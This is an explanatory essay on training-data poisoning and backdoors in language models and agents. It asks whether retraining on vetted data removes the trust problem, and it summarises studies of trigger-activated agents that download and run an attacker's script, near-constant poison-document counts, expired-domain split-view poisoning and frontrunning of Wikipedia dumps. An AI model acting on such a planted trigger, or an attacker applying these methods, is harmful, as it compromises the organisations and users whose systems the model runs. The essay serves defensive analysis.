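# Retraining on vetted data: whether it removes the trust problem or moves it into the training data

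## Why anyone would retrain, and what "vetted" can mean

Organisations commonly use AI models that somebody else built. The builder, or anyone who gained access to the builder's materials, can plant behaviour in a model, and the buyer has no reliable way to find it. One proposed answer is for buyers who cannot rule this out to reject the model and train a replacement on vetted data, meaning data that someone has checked. It is still unclear whether this removes the trust problem or only moves it into the data.

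Suppose a vendor offers a tax authority an AI agent that will run commands on the authority's servers. Staff try it on a few thousand ordinary tasks and it does well. They cannot learn from these tests how the agent behaves when it meets a phrase or file name that none of the tasks contained. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained agents with this kind of hidden flaw. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", an affected agent could answer with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. On standard benchmarks the largest tampered models averaged 58.5% and their untampered counterpart 58.3%, so the usual evaluation did not reveal the tampering. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the word, string or situation that activates it the trigger.

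The authority could search for the trigger, but trying every possible phrase would take too long. Five words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000 make about 3 × 10²³ combinations, which would take about ten billion years to test at a million a second, and a trigger could be longer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing document of a US research programme on planted backdoors, covers two better methods. One analyses the model's internal numbers, and the other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to a likely trigger. But the US standards institute NIST (2025), in its survey of attacks on machine learning, cautions that most defences against backdoors assume image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. It also cites theoretical work on backdoors that no inspection of the model could detect. Finding a backdoor would settle the matter, but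 if the search finds nothing, the authority knows little more than it did before.

### What training is, and where an attacker gets in

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions fit a body of text called the corpus. Developers measure the corpus in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so, as NIST warns, organisations may be unable to audit weights the way they can audit open-source software.

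Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage, which uses general data, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant or an agent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese open model whose larger version was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Its developers then trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, first on worked examples and then by rewarding good answers, and merged them into one model. Developers usually select post-training data themselves and keep it private, as Hu and colleagues point out, whereas anyone can publish a web page and wait for a crawler to collect it. Outsiders can therefore insert data most easily at the pretraining stage, although they can also do so in post-training that draws on large numbers of human contributors.

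Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. In the classic demonstration, from 2017, researchers stuck a small patch on some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such backdoor poisoning from indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse overall, and targeted poisoning, which causes errors on particular inputs that the attacker picked in advance. Indiscriminate poisoning shows up in ordinary performance figures, but a backdoor may not, which makes it the harder problem for a buyer.

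Cinà and colleagues also sort training arrangements by what the user leaves to others. Some users outsource the whole procedure to a third party. Others fine-tune, training a downloaded model a little further on their own data. They still depend on whoever made that model, and NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted through both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Fine-tuning the vendor's model would therefore not be enough for the tax authority, which would have to train from scratch. It would then control the process, but Cinà and colleagues still count training from scratch as a setting for poisoning, because the data comes from outside.

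Organisations do train from scratch. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model that a consortium built with money from the German economics ministry. The project is close to what the tax authority has in mind, although its main motives were sovereignty, openness and better German, and the paper does not present it as a response to a suspected backdoor. The training run took seven weeks in the spring of 2026, used up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips and processed about 27 trillion tokens. The team lists each source dataset with its size and the number of times the run repeated it, and names sources that it considered but left out. It complains that most open releases publish the weights and little more than a total token count. For commercially licensed text, however, the team itself gives outsiders only aggregate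 statistics.

### The objection

The case against retraining starts from the fact that weights are a product of data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US signals intelligence agency wrote with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, states the consequence, which is that an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic of the system. On this view a model is only as trustworthy as its corpus, and nobody has read the corpus. Retraining may even have left the authority worse off. It could have demanded documents from a known vendor, written penalties into the contract and sued, but it knows almost none of the people who wrote the web, any of whom could have added a page aimed at its future model. NIST says that in most cases no single entity controls all the data behind a large general-purpose model.

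Retraining does improve the authority's position. A dishonest vendor controls the data, the code and the finished weights, and could tailor a backdoor to this one customer, whereas a stranger on the web controls only some text. Hu and colleagues gave their simulated attacker no knowledge of the model's design, the rest of the corpus or the later training. Only experiments can show how much this ignorance limits an attacker, and the scope of the objection depends a good deal on the answer.

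The claim that nobody has read the corpus is literally true, and it will stay true because training corpora are far too long for anyone to read. At 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year and 0.75 words per token, one person can read 30 million words a year, or 40 million tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, describes FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens assembled from 96 snapshots (stored copies) of the web. Reading it would take that person about 375,000 working years. Fifteen trillion tokens is no longer a large figure. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes another Chinese model, trained on 15.5 trillion, and the 33 trillion used for the larger DeepSeek-V4 would take about 825,000 working years to read. The Soofi S training data would take 675,000, or somewhat less, since the run used some sources more than once.

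Even smaller corpora take a long time to read. The 100 billion tokens that Hu and colleagues used for their experiments are a modest amount by current standards, but one person would need 2,500 years to read them. *Wieszcz-XIX*, a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, has 3.1 billion words, which would take one person about a century and is just about feasible for a large team. Its builders audited the content before training on it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) says that outside auditors of the better-known corpora "keep finding what the builders did not report".

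Reading a sample doesn't help much either. A hundred people reading full time for a year would cover one part in 3,750 of a 15-trillion-token corpus. If an attacker had scattered 1,000 documents through it, people reading a random sample of that size would have a bit less than a one-in-four chance of finding any of them, and would then have to recognise that the document was planted. Skimming would also take too long. Common Crawl, a non-profit, collected 2.30 billion pages in its January 2026 crawl, according to the data catalogue of Purdue RCAC, a university computing centre. Skimming that one crawl at ten seconds a page would take about 3,200 working years.

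Vetting doesn't require people to read all the data, since software can read it faster, but somebody has to run the software. In 2026 the security firm Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open training data, for passwords and access keys. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the 187 million files contained 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. They included 8,594 database logins and 223 tokens that gave full write access to code on GitHub, where programmers store and share software. The raw web has the same problem. An earlier report from the firm, *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data*, dealt with keys in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

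This is good evidence because the credentials still worked. Owners normally cancel a key when they learn it has leaked, so for each of the 221,303, probably no one had both noticed the key and got its owner to act, even though the file was public. The evidence is limited because many of those datasets may never have trained anything important, and a leaked password is not poison. But passwords and keys are easier to detect than planted text. They tend to follow known formats, and a scanner can confirm a find by checking whether the key still works. Planted text has no fixed format, and there is no server to test it on. The scan therefore shows that machines can search a very large body of public data for something people know how to describe, but also that publishers had not removed even these easily detected credentials.

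### Three meanings of "vetted"

A seller who calls a dataset vetted may mean that the data hasn't changed since someone examined it (identity), that its source and handling are on record (origin), or that training on it does no damage (harmlessness). Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

A dataset's name is not enough to establish its identity, because publishers can change the contents after release. Hugging Face (2024) reports in its FineWeb changelog that in May 2024 it reprocessed and re-uploaded 11 of the dataset's crawls after finding a bug in the removal of duplicates. A later version added about 400 billion tokens to some crawls and dropped certain websites after a legal notice. These were honest, openly announced repairs, but two buyers who both trained "on FineWeb" may have used different text, and an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next.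 The usual remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes and that nobody can feasibly forge. Comparing fingerprints takes little computation even for a huge corpus, and nobody has to understand the text.

One of the leaked keys in Ayrey's scan illustrates the problem of origin. Someone pasted code into a chatbot with a live key to a Brazilian lending company's cloud account still in it. The exchange ended up in a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies of it later appeared in other datasets. A buyer who downloads one of those copies can confirm that its hash matches and still not know that the words came from an anonymous user's chat window. Data provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to it on the way, would help. But the record is only as good as the people who kept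 it, and even an accurate one can be as vague as "from the web", which covers billions of authors.

The tax authority's real aim is harmlessness. Hu and colleagues wrote many of their poisoned documents as ordinary technical prose. One is a programmer's note on a routine repair, which mentions in passing that a certain file path now triggers a command to fetch and run a script, as though this were a normal installation step. Suppose such a note sat in a public code archive under its author's real name. Its hash would match and its provenance would be complete, but a model could still learn the attacker's rule from it. The harm comes from what a model learns from the text, so no check that treats the corpus purely as a set of files can rule it out.

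Official guidance already treats identity, origin and harmlessness differently, though it doesn't use those names. NSA and its partners recommend hashes and digital signatures for identity. For origin, they recommend a signed log that users can add to but not rewrite. Their advice on harmlessness is weaker. They advise users of a dataset to verify "as much as possible" that it contains nothing malicious, and to consider asking suppliers to certify that it is free of "known compromised data", which a supplier who has never checked could do in good faith.

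The following sections test each claim in turn, after first establishing how little planted text an attacker needs.

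## How little poisoned text is enough

Until late 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, the share was 0.1%. For a 15-trillion-token corpus such as FineWeb, that is 15 billion tokens, more than three times the length of the whole Wieszcz-XIX corpus. If attackers had to supply a fixed share, the growth of training corpora would protect buyers such as the tax authority, because attackers would need to produce more poisoned text.

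### The number of documents matters more than their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule of thumb for using training compute well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

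The team tried to plant a crude behaviour, making the model produce gibberish when it met the trigger. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is from one token to the next, with and without the trigger. They counted a gap of more than 50 as a successful attack. The gap exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

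Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was no harder to poison. One person could produce 250 documents, and there are several ways to get them into a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines one of them, injecting text into other people's web pages.

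Souly and colleagues then varied the share of poisoned examples directly, from 0.1% to 5% of the training data. They took a partly trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The attack success rate, meaning how often the planted behaviour appears in tests that include the trigger, depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far and hardly at all on their share of the data. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed close together. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to its weights to learn the backdoor. An attacker whose documents land at random places in the corpus would get these without trying.

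Clean text doesn't dilute the poison. This could be partly because larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out. Another likely reason is that an invented trigger never appears in clean text, so a model can train on trillions of clean tokens without encountering anything that contradicts what it learned about the trigger.

General damage to a model follows a different pattern. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a much larger fraction of the training tokens, without trying to plant a backdoor, and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. If a corpus grows while the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, ε and the general damage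 both shrink, but Souly and colleagues' evidence suggests that the backdoor remains, so the authority would learn even less about poisoning from ordinary performance figures.

Fine-tuning gave much the same result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In their fitted formulas, the required number grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is 1.9 for 1,000 examples and 2.4 for 100,000. They warn that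 slightly different data could have produced a different formula. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more. When they cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

The figure of 250 has limits. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, and the team's largest model had 13 billion parameters. The team also trained its models on 20 tokens per parameter, far less text than many developers now use. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French-English models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, comes closer to current practice. Its developers planted two harmless triggers, one that switches the output to French and another that switches it to German, using 25,600 documents for each. Each document appeared once in training. The triggers worked about 90% of the time at 1.5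 billion parameters and about 99% at 24 billion.

So a backdoor can survive dilution in trillions of tokens, at least when the attacker supplies a hundred times as many documents as Souly and colleagues did. This doesn't show that 250 documents would have been enough. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), researchers who studied the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model got inconsistent results with the German trigger. They attributed this to the scarcity of German in the training data and worked only with the French trigger.

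### From gibberish to commands

The script-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied would harm the tax authority far more than gibberish would. They planted it in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, an open Chinese model family. They trained each model from random weights on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. In the main experiments they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. A language model wrote these documents, varying the technical field, topic and style so that only the rule connecting trigger and command stayed the same.

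The team then gave every model clean post-training, using worked examples of command-line use and general assistance, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewards for solving command-line tasks whose solutions software could check. They tested two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary string, the company name in a file path. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page.

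For each kind of trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test requests and had the agent answer each one 32 times. Their headline attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. The appendix also gives the rate for a single try. The table shows the average of three training runs at the end of post-training.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary string, at least one hit in 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, at least one hit in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
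|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure is more relevant when an attacker can wait, since an agent in daily use may meet the trigger hundreds of times and one success is enough. The single-try figure better reflects the risk on any one occasion, and it is still about half for the largest model with the ordinary string. With the rare string, the hits were concentrated on certain requests: 10.5% of requests produced at least one hit in 32 tries, compared with the 44% expected if every request had carried the same 1.8% risk per try.

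The ordinary string is the more worrying trigger for the authority, because the attacker doesn't have to do anything after planting the text. After the first stage of post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model reacted to paths that appeared in no poisoned document about as often as to paths that did (92.0% and 92.2%), so blocking a list of known bad paths would not have stopped the attack. Without the trigger, the models that had learned from this kind of poison produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers after post-training.

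Attack success rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating from three small model sizes, and results varied widely between runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the 32-try success rate for the ordinary string ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. The team tested lower doses on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string as the trigger and one run per dose. The 32-try rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus. The single-try rate at the smaller dose was 0.07%, roughly 22 answers out of 32,000. A smaller dose should not work better, and the team attributes the difference to noise. In five further runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes and both kinds of trigger, the finished agents never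 produced the command.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. Hu and colleagues' low-dose run used 2,500 poisoned documents, containing about 500,000 tokens, and they had almost no effect. Souly and colleagues reliably made models produce gibberish with slightly fewer tokens, 420,000. The comparison can't show whether this difference arises because running a particular command is a more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish, or because Hu and colleagues' final figures come after three further stages of clean training, while Souly and colleagues measured during and at the end of pretraining.

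### What clean training removes

The authority could worry less about its corpus if later clean training reliably erased backdoors, and some evidence supports this. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the poisoned Pythia model on clean data, the backdoor's success rate fell, but slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took several times as much clean training as the one before. Backdoors that all started with success rates near 100% faded at different speeds depending on how the team had mixed in the poison, and the team could not find a rule that explained the differences.

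Clean training also made the Pythia backdoor harder to detect, which would help an attacker. Just after poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor. With more clean training they soon stopped doing so, but the real trigger still worked much of the time. A tester who tried a similar string at that point would have seen nothing unusual.

Fine-tuning on clean data worked better. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training for the language-switching backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But these examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and the authority wouldn't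 know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training.

As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the earlier paper *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that backdoors that made models output gibberish survived post-training, while those that made models give harmful answers mostly didn't.

Hu and colleagues ran the more realistic test, and in their strongest case post-training made the backdoor more effective. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary string, the 32-try figure was 30.2% right after pretraining, before the model had learned the format users would address it in. It rose to 92.0% after the worked examples, then was 91.3% after the training on paired answers and 92.7% at the end. The clean examples taught the model to act as an agent, and it then acted on what it had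 learned from the poisoned documents.

How the attacker writes the poison seems to matter a great deal. For the same model and trigger, the final figure was 92.7% when Hu and colleagues used prose that stated the rule as a fact, but only 3.2% when they used imitation chat transcripts in which an assistant responds to the trigger. They suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but leave a false belief about the world intact. This might also explain some of the difference from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned examples showed the behaviour rather than describing it. Many developers finish pretraining with a stage of higher-quality data. These experiments did not include such a stage, and Hu and colleagues don't know whether a backdoor would outlast it.

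Vetting only the post-training data is therefore not enough for the authority. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, all of that data was clean, and the agents still ran the attacker's command. Vetting it is still worthwhile, because fewer than a hundred bad examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The data is also small enough to read in full. Hu and colleagues used about 150,000 worked examples, which would take one person fifteen months of full-time work at a minute each.

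Retraining from scratch can plant the same backdoor again if the new model learns from the same corpus. Hu and colleagues in effect tested this by training each of their main models three times with different random seeds. At 4 billion parameters, all three runs acquired the ordinary-string backdoor, with 32-try figures between 87.9% and 96.7%. A different model design might not help either, because their simulated attacker didn't know the design. Retraining shuts out a dishonest vendor. But if the vendor was honest and picked up the backdoor from public web text, an authority that downloads the same text may get it too, and a buyer who can't find the backdoor can hardly tell where it came from.

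### What a spot check would find

Suppose an attacker has placed 250 documents in a corpus of a billion, and the authority's staff read a million documents chosen at random. Each planted document has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. At a minute per document, reading the sample would take one person more than eight working years. To raise the chance to 95%, the staff would have to read about 12 million documents, which would take one person a century.

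Finding even one planted document could be very valuable, because if the planted documents share a fixed trigger, software can search the whole corpus for it within hours or days and remove the rest. Without a trigger to search for, finding them by reading is impractical. To cut 250 planted documents to 100, the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, staff would have to read 600 million documents on average. With software filters, the outcome depends on the share of planted documents they catch.

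A larger attack is more likely to show up in a random sample of a million documents. The sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one of 2,500 planted documents, and it would include about 500 of the 500,000 that Hu and colleagues used at their full dose. With the full dose, the staff would almost certainly come across poisoned documents, though they might mistake them for routine technical notes. On present evidence, an attacker who wants to control an agent faces a trade-off, because a few hundred documents are easy to hide but had no effect in Hu and colleagues' tests. Larger models may need fewer poisoned documents, which would make the trade-off less of an obstacle.

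### Harm without a trigger

Planted text can also do damage without a backdoor, so that a model gives false answers without anyone typing a secret phrase. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a language model's training data. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts then increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. Commercial manipulation can work in the same way. After one of the attacks in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a model that was asked a plain question about two brands of printer convincingly recommended the one the attacker favoured.

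Souly and colleagues' result may not carry over to medical misinformation. Clean data contains nothing about a backdoor's invented trigger, but it contains a lot about common drugs and diseases, most of which contradicts the misinformation. More clean data might therefore weaken a planted falsehood, even though it would leave a backdoor intact.

Falsehoods are also easier to check. Alber and colleagues compared the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical concepts. According to Artsi and colleagues, this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The tax authority could check statements about tax law in a similar way, but it has no list of every phrase that might set off a hidden command. Attackers would have places to plant medical falsehoods, since about 27.4% of the medical concepts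 in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

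## Pages changed between indexing, snapshot and download

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get it onto pages that a developer will use, out of the billions on the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noted that hundreds of papers had taken this step for granted, and they tested whether an attacker with little money or skill could manage it. They found that attackers can often learn which pages to target, because the makers of popular datasets publish the addresses they use, and some copy pages on a predictable timetable. An attacker can then change a page after someone has checked it, or just before someone copies it.

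### Datasets that are only lists

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, usually with a caption for each picture, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Their makers publish these index datasets instead of the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, from the non-profit organisation LAION, lists more than five billion pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes.

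*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes how curators make these lists. They extract picture addresses and their accompanying text from archived pages in Common Crawl, download the pictures, use them to filter the list and try out models, and then publish the list without the pictures. A site's owner can replace or delete a picture at any time, so even the curators may not get the one that appeared on the archived page. Everyone who uses the list later has to download the pictures again. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that this is true of DataComp CommonPool, an April 2023 list with 12.8 billion entries, whose users must scrape the web for the pictures.

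The curators' checks therefore apply only to the pictures they saw. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what an address serves after the curators have checked it and before a user downloads it. The attacker could break into a website or pressure its owner, but Carlini and colleagues studied a simpler method, buying expired domain names.

If a site owner stops renewing a domain name, anyone can register it. Suppose a bakery closes and lets its domain lapse while a dataset still lists forty photographs from its website. Whoever registers the name next decides what those forty addresses return. The new owner doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later download will fetch the new pictures. The new owner can't change the captions, because they are in the published list, but an attacker can look for domains whose captions already suit the purpose. Criminals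 were buying lapsed domains long before anyone used them for training data. Carlini and colleagues cite cases involving defunct banks and websites that supplied code to other sites.

### How much of a dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which of these domains a registrar offered for sale, leaving out those that speculators were holding, and worked out what share of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar. They later added three datasets that came out after the first version of their paper. The shares in the last column are minimums.

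| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
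| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, so an attacker can usually buy control of a larger share of their data. In the large recent datasets, a smaller share still amounts to far more images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled about 190 images in PubFig, but at least 200,000 in LAION-400M and 230,000 in LAION-2B-en. If the number of poisoned items matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for text, the large datasets were more exposed.

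At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of any of the datasets cost less than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and about 75,000 in COYO-700M.

Using a dataset as soon as it appears doesn't avoid the problem. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The dataset's makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains they visited early on had expired before they published the list.

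### Who would have received the changed pictures

Buying a lapsed domain affects developers only if some of them still download from it instead of using copies they saved years ago. To find out how many people were still downloading, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the ten original datasets: the three available domains with the most images and three picked at random. From August 2022 they logged the requests that reached these domains, about 15 million a month.

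To exclude the many requests from ordinary visitors and general web crawlers, the team counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of that address's requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. Over six months, more than 800 downloads met these conditions, and the team could have poisoned any of them.

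The order of the requests supports this count. Most users of Conceptual 12M requested its images in the order of the published list, which is random, so they were probably working through the list. Some finished in a few hours, while others took several weeks. The true number of exposed downloads was probably higher, because the test misses anyone who spread a download over several machines or used only part of a dataset. Developers rarely download the billion-image lists in full and more often use smaller selections such as LAION-Aesthetics, which include some of the same lapsed addresses.

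Carlini and colleagues didn't poison anything. Their servers returned a "not found" error for every image request. Each site also had a notice offering to return the domain to an owner who had let it expire by accident, but nobody contacted them.

### What a thousand pictures can do

Earlier attacks on image models had assumed that the attacker could write the captions as well as change the images, and had used datasets of about three million images. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could succeed by changing only the images, in a dataset more than a hundred times larger. On their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or one in 400,000. The replaced images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained an open version of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, on the altered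 dataset.

In one attack, they tried to make the model put a particular picture in a wrong category of their choice. They succeeded about 60% of the time across ten categories. In the other, they tried to get a particular picture flagged as unsafe by the filter that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The 400 million other images in the dataset didn't protect the model. These were targeted attacks rather than backdoors, and the team tested them on only one model design.

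The tax authority can largely avoid split-view poisoning if its agent works only with text. Corpora such as FineWeb contain the text itself, so a page that changes after the crawl doesn't change what the authority downloads. The risk returns if the agent has to read scanned receipts or photographed forms, because its developers would probably need large sets of captioned images, and many of these are index datasets.

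### Whether anyone has done it

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. For CC-3M, they could compare these with the original images. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one that matched, but it belonged to a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files found two more candidates. In both cases, the original owner had let the registration lapse, renewed it and saved the images in a different form.

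LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original image files, so the team compared numerical summaries of what each picture showed. By August 2022, 183 million of the 408 million images no longer closely matched their original summaries. They were spread over 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The team examined a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

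This is reasonable evidence that nobody had attacked CC-3M on a large scale by buying domains. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker, since the team looked at fewer than one in a thousand of the domains with changed images, and an attacker may need only a thousand pictures. Almost half of the images had changed, apparently for ordinary reasons, so a few malicious changes would be easy to miss. The search also doesn't cover the years since.

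### Whether recent lists include hashes

Curators can protect users from split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, so users can discard any file that has changed. When Carlini and colleagues began, only PubFig and FaceScrub had such hashes, and nearly all the programs people used to download those two datasets ignored them. The team warned the maintainers of all ten original datasets. Six of the datasets now come with hashes of the image contents: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains, but it protects only users who turn it on.

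Other curators have adopted hashes too. Each entry in the published index of CommonPool, which *DataComp* (2023) describes, has a hash field labelled "Safeguard for data poisoning". LAION (2024) says it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of Carlini and colleagues' work. It reused them for Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion links, so that users can reject any picture that LAION hasn't already checked. Two much smaller datasets from November 2026 also include hashes, *CHICO* (2026) for pictures of cultural heritage items and *UMAMI* (2026) for many of its food photographs.

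But MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC all came without hashes, even though they appeared after Carlini and colleagues had publicised the attack. Researchers also still download older lists. *Theia* (2026) describes a program for collecting 100,000 images from Incidents1M, which its makers published as labels and web addresses. The program skips dead addresses and checks that each download is complete and isn't an error page that looks like an image file. These checks deal with broken links, but they would accept an intact picture from a domain's new owner.

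### Edits that survive only in the copy

Attackers can change some websites they don't own. Many sites accept public comments, and anyone can edit most of Wikipedia. Volunteers soon revert most obvious vandalism, about half of it within five minutes according to Carlini and colleagues. A bad edit made at a random time is therefore unlikely to end up in a training corpus.

Developers normally train on snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its pages and instead offers dumps, which are snapshots of its entire contents. Many corpora include text from these dumps. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large public text corpus. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a bad edit just before the dump program reaches the article. The edit stays in the dump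 even if a volunteer reverts it on the site a minute later.

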